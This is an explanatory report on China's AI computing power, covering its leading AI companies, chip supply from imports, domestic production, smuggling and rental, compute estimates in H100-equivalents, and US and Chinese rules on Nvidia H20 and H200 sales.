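# Computing power and the AI race in China, and ByteDance's place in it

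## The companies, the chips and the units of computing power

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese technology companies have competed with American developers, and with one another, to build large AI models. Much of the competition is over computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips installed by the thousand in data centres. Companies use these chips to train the models and then run them for users. Chinese factories make too few of the chips to meet demand. American companies design the best ones, but the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, and the Chinese government has blocked some foreign chips to help its own chipmakers. Each Chinese company therefore gets its supply from a mix of purchases, rentals and domestic chips. ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, spends more on compute than any other Chinese company.

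### The companies

Seven companies appear throughout. Three are large internet groups whose other businesses help to pay for AI.

ByteDance is private, so it publishes no regular accounts. Its research unit, Seed, develops the models behind the chatbot Doubao. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a survey of data centres by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Doubao has 345 million monthly users. Alibaba, an e-commerce group with a large cloud business, develops the Qwen models and has its own AI chips. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, also trains models but has had more trouble getting hardware. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reports that Tencent's capital expenditure fell during 2025 because it could not obtain enough AI chips.

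The other four are start-ups. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer backs DeepSeek, which became famous in January 2025 with a model that worked through problems step by step. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng: "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.AI, still widely known by its older name, Zhipu, started in 2019 with support from Tsinghua University, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2025). It makes the GLM models and sells mostly to businesses and public bodies. MiniMax, in Shanghai, earns most of its money from consumer apps, including the AI companion Talkie and the video generator Hailuo.

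Investments and chip rentals link these companies. Tencent has invested in all four start-ups, and Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with 12.6%, according to WireScreen (2026), a firm that traces Chinese corporate ownership. The start-ups also rent chips from the big groups' cloud businesses. A company like Alibaba can therefore be a start-up's rival, shareholder and supplier of computing power.

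Which of them own data centres depends on whether owning means having the building or only the servers in it. Alibaba and ByteDance have operated large data centres for years, and Tencent builds them to its own design. But ByteDance rents nearly all of its space, which Everlyn and colleagues put at roughly a fifth of all the data-centre capacity delivered in China. It rents mostly through colocation, in which a landlord supplies the building, power and cooling and the tenant brings the servers. A start-up that rents from a cloud provider doesn't own the servers either. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which draws on the two companies' prospectuses, MiniMax told investors before its stock-market listing in January 2026 that it had no training clusters of its own. Zhipu bought some computing hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud providers.

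That may be changing. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found MiniMax hiring people to help build its own data centres, DeepSeek advertising a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot looking for someone to coordinate rented cloud capacity with its own facilities. Job advertisements are evidence of a company's plans, but they give little indication of how many chips it has installed.

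The companies also differ in which models they release. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers set during training, are public. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of key open-weight releases from 2023 to August 2026. Its Chinese entries come from Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, with none from ByteDance or Tencent. ByteDance has an open-weight line, Seed-OSS, but has not released the main models behind Doubao.

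Even the companies that release their models' weights set limits. Alibaba did not release the weights of a model from its top "Max" tier until August 2026, according to the journalist 吕's *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (2026). Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to the model and has taken in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate contract. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires a second approval before it releases the weights of a model already cleared for its own website, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

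### Training and inference

Training a language model starts with pre-training. The model processes an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reports an estimate by ByteDance's Seed team that the leading laboratories abroad may use nearly 200 trillion tokens for pre-training, at least half of them synthetic (written by other models).

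Later training, called post-training, makes the resulting model useful. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks many times and reward the attempts that succeed. Inference means running the finished model, as happens each time Doubao replies to a user.

As a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, and training it takes about six, because the program must also work out how to change each parameter. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and activates 95 billion of them per token, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). Running it therefore takes roughly 190 billion operations per token, and training it takes roughly 570 billion.

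All of this work consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do all of it. Training and inference also overlap. When a model attempts a task a thousand times in post-training, the chips spend most of their time generating text, as they do when serving users. Producing synthetic data also requires inference. Seed estimates that a developer may have to generate about 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion good enough for training.

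So a company with many users faces a trade-off. While a chip is answering Doubao's users, for example, Seed can't use it for its next model. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argued in July 2026 that the Chinese laboratories have far less compute than their American counterparts but can put a larger share of it into training. Training includes more than the final run that produces a released model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs behind its released models took about a tenth of that. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

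### What makes an AI chip useful

Chipmakers advertise arithmetic speed, which is usually the limit in training, but memory is more often the limit in inference. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, draws this distinction in comparing chips made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market.

A rough calculation shows why memory speed matters for inference. If Qwen3.8-Max fit on a single Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, the chip's peak speed would allow it to do the arithmetic for about 10,000 tokens a second. But before it can produce a token, it has to fetch the model's 95 billion active parameters from memory. At one byte each, that is 95 gigabytes, and the H100's memory delivers about 3,350 gigabytes a second, enough for about 35 tokens. Serving many users at once helps a good deal,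 because one fetch can then be used for several of them, but the processor still often waits for the memory. Nvidia's later H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so it is better at inference even though its peak arithmetic speed is the same.

Qwen3.8-Max is far too large for one chip. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so just storing the model at one byte per parameter would take 30 of them. Training takes thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. If the links between them are slow, expensive processors sit idle.

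Most AI developers have written and tuned their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so moving to another maker's chips means redoing much of that work. Wu and colleagues found ByteDance advertising for an engineer to speed up its inference system with CUDA. Another ByteDance posting gave priority to applicants who knew Ascend and Cambricon, two Chinese lines of AI chips. The company evidently depends on Nvidia and is recruiting people to reduce that dependence.

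No single company makes all of an AI chip. A company such as Nvidia, or Huawei in China, designs the processor and writes its software. A foundry then manufactures it. Nvidia uses TSMC of Taiwan, and Huawei uses SMIC of China for its Ascend chips. The fast memory beside the processor, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Memory makers build HBM in layered stacks, and Nvidia's H100 has five stacks while its H200 has six. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory. A shortage at any of these steps holds up the finished chip, and IFP's report describes China as short of both advanced processors and HBM.

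### Two units: the H100-equivalent and total processing performance

One chip can do many times the work of another, so computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than in number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers in the calculation. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and Epoch AI chose 8-bit because the large laboratories now use it widely.

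US export law has a different measure, total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations. With 16-bit numbers, the chip runs at half the speed, so its TPP is the same. The formula multiplies by the bit length so that a maker can't change the score just by quoting a different format.

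For most chips, therefore, dividing TPP by 15,832 gives H100e, but this doesn't hold for the newest ones. Nvidia's B300 performs three times as many operations with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so its TPP is 50% higher when calculated from the 4-bit speed. The extra speed is useful only if developers can train with such coarse numbers, and in December 2025 IFP's researchers knew of no leading company that did so at scale.

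BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes the export rules, requires a licence to sell China a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also controls chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the test as total performance, performance density, and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. The H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold and almost ten times the second. TPP can also measure a whole installation. A November 2026 rule on overseas data centres sets its limit at 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s.

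Training a model of Qwen3.8-Max's size on 200 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, by the rule of thumb above. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at its peak 8-bit speed would need 33 days. No real cluster runs at its peak for long, and at a third of that speed the job would take more than three months.

That gap between peak and practice is the main weakness of both units, which are based on specification sheets and leave out memory, links and software. A Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip with equal scores may do quite different amounts of useful work, and a total in H100e will tend to overstate the computing power of whichever country has the weaker software. The shipment numbers are also uncertain, and the top of Epoch AI's range for a given chip is typically about twice the bottom. Totals also depend on whether they count the chips a company owns or the chips it uses. Epoch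 AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts these separately. MiniMax, for example, owned almost no chips and rented many, so a count of owned chips would miss nearly all the computing power it used.

### The American controls up to May 2025

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for the sale to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment (Federal Register, 2023). That rule's thresholds also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with others, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the thresholds around TPP and performance density, which covered those versions too. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the Biden administration's last days, would have extended licensing to the whole world, in tiers, and controlled the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in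 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

China also regulates these companies. Under its 2023 regulation on generative AI, a company must register with the authorities any public AI service that could sway public opinion. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites the regulation for its equal emphasis on development and security.

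## How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, gives the most detailed public count of China's AI computing power. It estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100e, with a range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The same month, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or a little more than 1 million H100e. The Chinese government publishes its own total in a different unit. Much of the disagreement comes from what each figure covers. ChinaTalk counted every chip that Chinese companies can use, including rented ones. Epoch AI counted only chips that Chinese companies had bought through official channels, and the government counts capacity inside China.

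### The supply-side count

ChinaTalk added up four sources of chips:

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 0.46 million | 0.40–0.57 million |
| Smuggled into China | 0.45 million | 0.19–1.35 million |
| Made in China | 0.90 million | 0.56–1.10 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60–1.80 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

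The legal purchases are nearly all Nvidia chips. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls, then about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, versions with slower links between chips, before the October 2023 controls. They then bought almost 1.5 million H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia sold in China until April 2025. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so together they add just 224,000 H100e. Nvidia doesn't publish unit sales for these chips. Epoch AI infers them from what Chinese customers spent, as its *Methodology* explains, and ChinaTalk used those estimates.

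ChinaTalk is most confident in its count of Nvidia chips, which comes to 1.9 million since 2020. But the market research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards to China in 2025 alone, according to Tom's Hardware. IDC probably includes weaker cards that ChinaTalk leaves out. Each would add little computing power, but there may be many of them.

Huawei accounts for about 0.70 million of the 0.90 million H100e made in China, from roughly 1.25 million Ascend chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, worth about 70,000 H100e, and eight smaller makers supply the rest. Company reports give a fair idea of how many chips these firms have sold, but the chips' speed is less certain, especially for Huawei's. Some of the smaller makers' figures stop at June 2025, so they are probably too low.

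ChinaTalk started with an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It counted each one as an H100, although CNAS had assumed that many were older A100s. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculated the total 200,000 times, each time drawing new random values for the uncertain inputs. The median total was 312,000 H100e. ChinaTalk had raised it by 30%, from 240,000, after news broke of a criminal case over one alleged smuggling scheme at the server maker Supermicro.

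The estimate for rented chips is the weakest. ChinaTalk listed the overseas data centres that Chinese companies are known or reported to use, estimated a range for each, and then applied a multiplier to account for those nobody has found. The largest uncertainty on the list is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle built for ByteDance. There is very little evidence about what the multiplier should be. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would say.

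ChinaTalk's range for the total is crude. It roughly runs from the sum of the four low ends, 1.75 million, to the sum of the four high ends, 4.8 million, as if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors were independent, a 90% range would be nearer 2.2 to 4 million. But this assumes that the ranges for the parts are sound, and those for smuggled and rented chips depend heavily on judgement.

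### Working back from demand

The next day ChinaTalk published a second estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which was based on the work the chips do and also came to 2.8 million H100e. The two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished.

Inference for chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses would keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Business customers need the most, 50,000, assuming Chinese firms use about 40% as much as American ones. Recommendation systems such as Douyin's take another 30,000. Some 300 million casual users, who send a few short queries a day, need only about 1,000. Chips that serve users also spend time waiting for requests and for memory. Assuming they work 55% of the time, the total needed rises to 431,000.

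The estimate for training starts from DeepSeek's disclosure that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. It adds 50% to allow for suspected under-reporting by Chinese laboratories, then scales the figure up to cover five large developers, ten medium-sized ones and various state users. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip, so that total requires about 128,000 H100e.

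Together that makes about 558,000 H100e, which the author calls the minimum China could have. The last step allows for chips that are in transit, in reserve or not yet running:

558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million

The 20% is a judgement based on conversations and on figures other people have proposed. At 10% the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Because the 20% is so uncertain, the match with the supply-side count is weak evidence for either number.

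Another problem is that the author defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle time between user requests and between training runs. On that definition, the 20% should divide only the chips actually at work. These are the 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year, which gives a total of only 1.4 million. It's also hard to believe that companies leave four-fifths of their rented chips idle. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology puts the utilisation of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4%, according to 闫 (2026), in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*. That figure covers facilities of every kind, though, and may measure something other than how hard the chips work.

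One reader of ChinaTalk objected from the other side, citing the Chinese government's claim that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day. The demand-side article assumes that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, and at that rate 140 trillion a day would take 7.3 million H100e running non-stop. The assumed rate is probably far too low. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* cites a benchmark in which a rack of 72 Nvidia B300 chips processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or about 46 million an hour for each chip and roughly 18 million per H100e. The benchmark favoured Nvidia by using short prompts and specially tuned software, but its rate is still more than twenty times the assumed one. The demand-side article therefore seems to have greatly underestimated both the number of tokens and the number each chip can process. These errors push its estimate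 in opposite directions, which may be why the result looks plausible.

### Chips owned and chips used

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the ownership figure of just over 5% for the end of 2025. The figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought through official channels, and excludes smuggled and rented chips. By this measure, all companies in China combined owned less computing power than any one of the largest American cloud groups. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, while China's share fell, according to Epoch AI.

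ChinaTalk's figures give a share close to "just over 5%". Its counts of legal imports (0.46 million H100e) and Huawei chips (0.70 million) add up to 1.16 million, which is 5.8% of the world total of about 20 million given by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the ownership data at the time overstated the world total by about 1 million, and 1.16 million is 5.5% of 21 million. Epoch AI also counts slightly fewer legal Nvidia chips than ChinaTalk does, which would bring the share closer to 5%.

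Adding the chips that Epoch AI left out gives ChinaTalk's total. Measured against a world total of 20 million H100e, the other Chinese-made chips add 1.0 percentage point, smuggled chips add 2.3 and rented chips add 5.1. That brings China to about 14% of the world's AI compute. The two sources therefore hardly disagree about the chips they both count. The gap between 5% and 14% comes mostly from smuggled and rented chips, for which the evidence is poorest.

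Newer estimates of smuggled and rented compute have moved in opposite directions. In late April, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put smuggling through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumed more of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. In May, King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) put rented compute between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is roughly everything cloud companies had left to rent after supplying the American laboratories, and King thinks the truth is probably near the lower one. With 660,000 for smuggling and 670,000 for renting, ChinaTalk's total becomes 2.7 million H100e, almost the same as before.

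In October 2026 ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, again put China's remote access at about 1 million H100e that year and reported a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the forecast is right, China will then be renting as much compute abroad as ChinaTalk counted from all sources in April 2026.

Even 2.8 million H100e is not much for a whole country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. By that estimate, Anthropic was using about as much computing power as all Chinese companies had acquired in legal imports and Huawei chips.

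### The official totals

China's government reports "intelligent computing" capacity in exaflops, where one exaflop is a billion billion (10¹⁸) operations per second. The industry ministry announced 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, according to China Daily (2026). Converting this to H100e requires knowing how many bits each number in the calculation has, because an H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers (about 990 trillion operations a second) as with 8-bit ones.

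| Date | Official total (exaflops) | H100e if 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | 0.40 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 0.80 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 0.95 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 1.10 million |

The 16-bit column is almost certainly the right one. The National Data Administration's annual report, which Huanqiu (2026) quoted, labels the end-2025 figure as 16-bit. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025), from a state research institute, labels the June 2025 figure the same way, as does Xinhua (2026) for June 2026. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the March figure without a label. However, if data-centre owners reported the doubled speeds that Nvidia also advertises, which assume that chips skip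 some calculations, the true totals would be half as large.

On the 16-bit reading, China had 1.61 million H100e at the end of 2025. The components of ChinaTalk's estimate, excluding rented chips, add up to 1.82 million. The two totals are close given how different the methods are, and chips that had arrived but were not yet running could explain the gap. The 8-bit reading would give 0.80 million, which is less than legal imports and Huawei chips alone combined.

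The growth is harder to explain. The official total doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 810,000 H100e in six months. Legal H20 sales had stopped by then, and ChinaTalk's figure for all Chinese-made chips to date is only 904,000. Unless China had more chips than ChinaTalk found, some of the increase must be chips that arrived earlier but entered service or the statistics late. The increase in the first half of 2026 seems to fit the shipment figures better. Companies shipped about 2 million AI chips to Chinese customers in those six months, according to IDC figures in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), and the official total rose by about 600,000 H100e. That is 0.30 H100e per chip, close to the average of 0.31 in ChinaTalk's count of legal and Chinese-made chips.

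If rented compute was still about 1 million H100e, the June figure would mean that Chinese companies could use roughly 3.2 million H100e in mid-2026.

Older official figures are not comparable with these, probably because they used 32-bit numbers, on which an H100 is about fifteen times slower than on 16-bit ones. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gave 90 exaflops of AI capacity for the end of 2024, and six months later the figure was 788. If the 90 exaflops were 16-bit, they would equal about 91,000 H100e, less than half of what Chinese companies had bought from Nvidia by the end of 2023.

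The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) is based on a similar mix-up. It compares the 1,882 exaflops with China's entries in the Top500 list of supercomputers. That list includes only machines whose owners choose to enter them, and ranks them by a test that uses 64-bit numbers.

In September 2026 Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46% (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). These figures can't refer to the same stock of AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, because five American companies alone own 71% of that. They probably include ordinary servers too.

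### What H100-equivalents hide

The H20 shows how misleading the unit can be. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is about a fifth faster, at 4,000 gigabytes a second. In the earlier rough calculation for Qwen3.8-Max, an H100's memory was fast enough for about 35 tokens a second, and an H20's would be fast enough for 42. The H100 becomes faster once about 45 users share each fetch, because arithmetic then limits the H20.

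China's 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but to about 1.8 million in memory speed. China is therefore better equipped to answer users than its total in H100e suggests.

China is worse equipped for training the largest models. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, many of them the newest, and the other has about 7 million mostly weak ones. The second country has to split every large job across many more chips, and links between chips are much slower than the memory beside each processor. In a group of eight Nvidia B200s, the memory moves 64 terabytes a second in total, while the links between the chips move 14.4. As a cluster grows, its chips spend more time waiting for one another. China looks like the second country, since the roughly 4.4 million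 legal and Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's April count add up to only 1.37 million H100e.

The H100e unit also undervalues the newest American chips because it leaves out their extra speed with 4-bit numbers. ChinaTalk reports that developers have begun to train models in that format. If they can do so widely, the American lead is larger than the H100e totals show.

The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are often Blackwells, so they may matter more than their share of the total suggests. Their distance from China makes little difference during training, because they mostly exchange data with other chips in the same data centre. That makes the delay in sending data between countries a weak reason to doubt that Chinese companies could use them for large training runs, as ChinaTalk did. One reader suggested that restrictions on sending Chinese users' data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

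A national total also doesn't show how many chips are in one place. The National Data Administration counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

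## Buying American chips under two governments' limits

A Chinese company needs permission from two governments to buy Nvidia's better chips legally. BIS must license the export, and the Chinese authorities must then let the chips into the mainland. Until the summer of 2025 Washington was the main obstacle. Since then it has mostly been Beijing, and in 2026 BIS approved far more chips than Chinese companies were able to import.

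### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below BIS's thresholds, so at first it could sell the chip to China without a licence. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth between 2024 and April 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about $12,000 a chip, or roughly $80,000 per H100e. Epoch AI values an actual H100 at about $25,000 in its smuggling data, so Chinese companies were paying more than three times as much for the same arithmetic speed. The H20's fast memory made it much better value for inference.

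In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, and sales stopped. The department reversed its position in July, when Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences. According to Wccftech, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek.

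Sales still didn't resume, because this time China blocked them. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoor", but the Chinese government then restricted imports.

### American licences for the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 does more than six times as much arithmetic per second.

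The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications for such chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. By its published specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above it. The H200 is well within both limits, while Nvidia's newer B200 far exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

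The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American customers.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
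- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and an application to ship one directly from there to China still faces a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff on arrival, which could be as much as $6,250 on a $25,000 chip. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably another reason for the detour.

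### What BIS approved

The best evidence on the licences is BIS's own records, which Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made public on November 19, 2026. The applications covered 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee also said Nvidia had asked to use some intermediaries that might be fronts for smuggling.

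The United States approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China from December 2025 through May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. It approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Those four add up to 272,000, less than a third of the total. ByteDance also won approval.

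An H200 has the same processor as an H100, so the approved chips would equal at least 879,000 H100e. That is nearly twice the 460,000 that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies had ever bought legally from foreign suppliers, and close to its figure for all the AI chips made in China.

The approvals are only an upper limit on what Nvidia and AMD may ship. Under the 50% rule, the two companies could ship all 879,000 only if they had supplied American customers with about 1.76 million of the same products. To ship the full 3.4 million, they would need to have supplied American customers with 6.8 million.

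### What reached China

By July, about ten Chinese companies had American approval, but almost no chips had arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that there had been "very few shipments" and that the quantity was "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import the first batches of H200 chips, deciding on each import separately. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States was thought to allow each company as many as 100,000 chips, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. The House records list a higher allowance for Tencent, at 150,000.

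The January rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies' sites in other countries, so Tencent couldn't simply send its H200s to a data centre in Malaysia. Hong Kong is an exception because US export law treats it as part of China, while mainland customs treats it as a separate territory. A chip can enter Hong Kong with an American licence and be held there until a Chinese one is granted.

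In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, said that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in recent months. Ten thousand would be less than 7% of what BIS had approved for Tencent.

A batch of 10,000 chips is useful but small. The earlier example's training run, for a model the size of Qwen3.8-Max, would occupy all of them for more than six months.

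On November 17 Nvidia reported it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, then said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to send more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already waiting in Hong Kong, so Nvidia would have had little reason to send more.

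The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 96,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost $15 billion. The rest can't have arrived much earlier, because Kessler's "trivial" in July covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Nvidia may not record a sale until the customer accepts the chips, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. The $2.4 billion is consistent with the reported deliveries, since 96,000 chips would be enough to give nine or ten companies about 10,000 each. Chinese companies therefore probably received around 100,000 H200s on the mainland, or about a ninth of the number approved.

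### Why Beijing refuses chips its companies want

Chinese developers have good reason to want Nvidia chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites data showing that only two of 22 notable models developed in China were trained on Chinese chips. China's government doesn't dispute the need for more computing power, but it is reluctant to rely more on American technology, as AsiaOne reported.

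Part of the worry is that the supply could stop at any time. In April 2025, Washington cut off the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. A company that built its next data centres around the H200 might be unable to expand them a year later.

As long as Chinese engineers can get Nvidia chips, they have less reason to rewrite their programs for Huawei's. That leaves Huawei with fewer of the demanding customers it needs to find the faults in its software. American officials welcome this effect. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

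Protecting Chinese chipmakers' sales seems a weaker reason for now. They can't make enough chips to meet demand, so most H200s would add to the country's computing power without displacing a Chinese chip. If the 600,000 figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong equal about a fifth of all the computing power that Chinese companies could use in mid-2026. That is a lot to give up for independence later, which may be why Beijing lets in small batches instead of banning the chip outright.

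When China first turned down the H20, it might have been holding out for a better chip. But by January 2026 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the much better H200 too, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). This suggests that China's real objection is to depending on American chips, though Beijing may still hope for Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't license for China.

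### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Some companies get restricted chips without an American licence. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, long said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Kessler contradicted this, according to Quartz. Documentary evidence also contradicts Huang, although the cases researchers can fully document are small.

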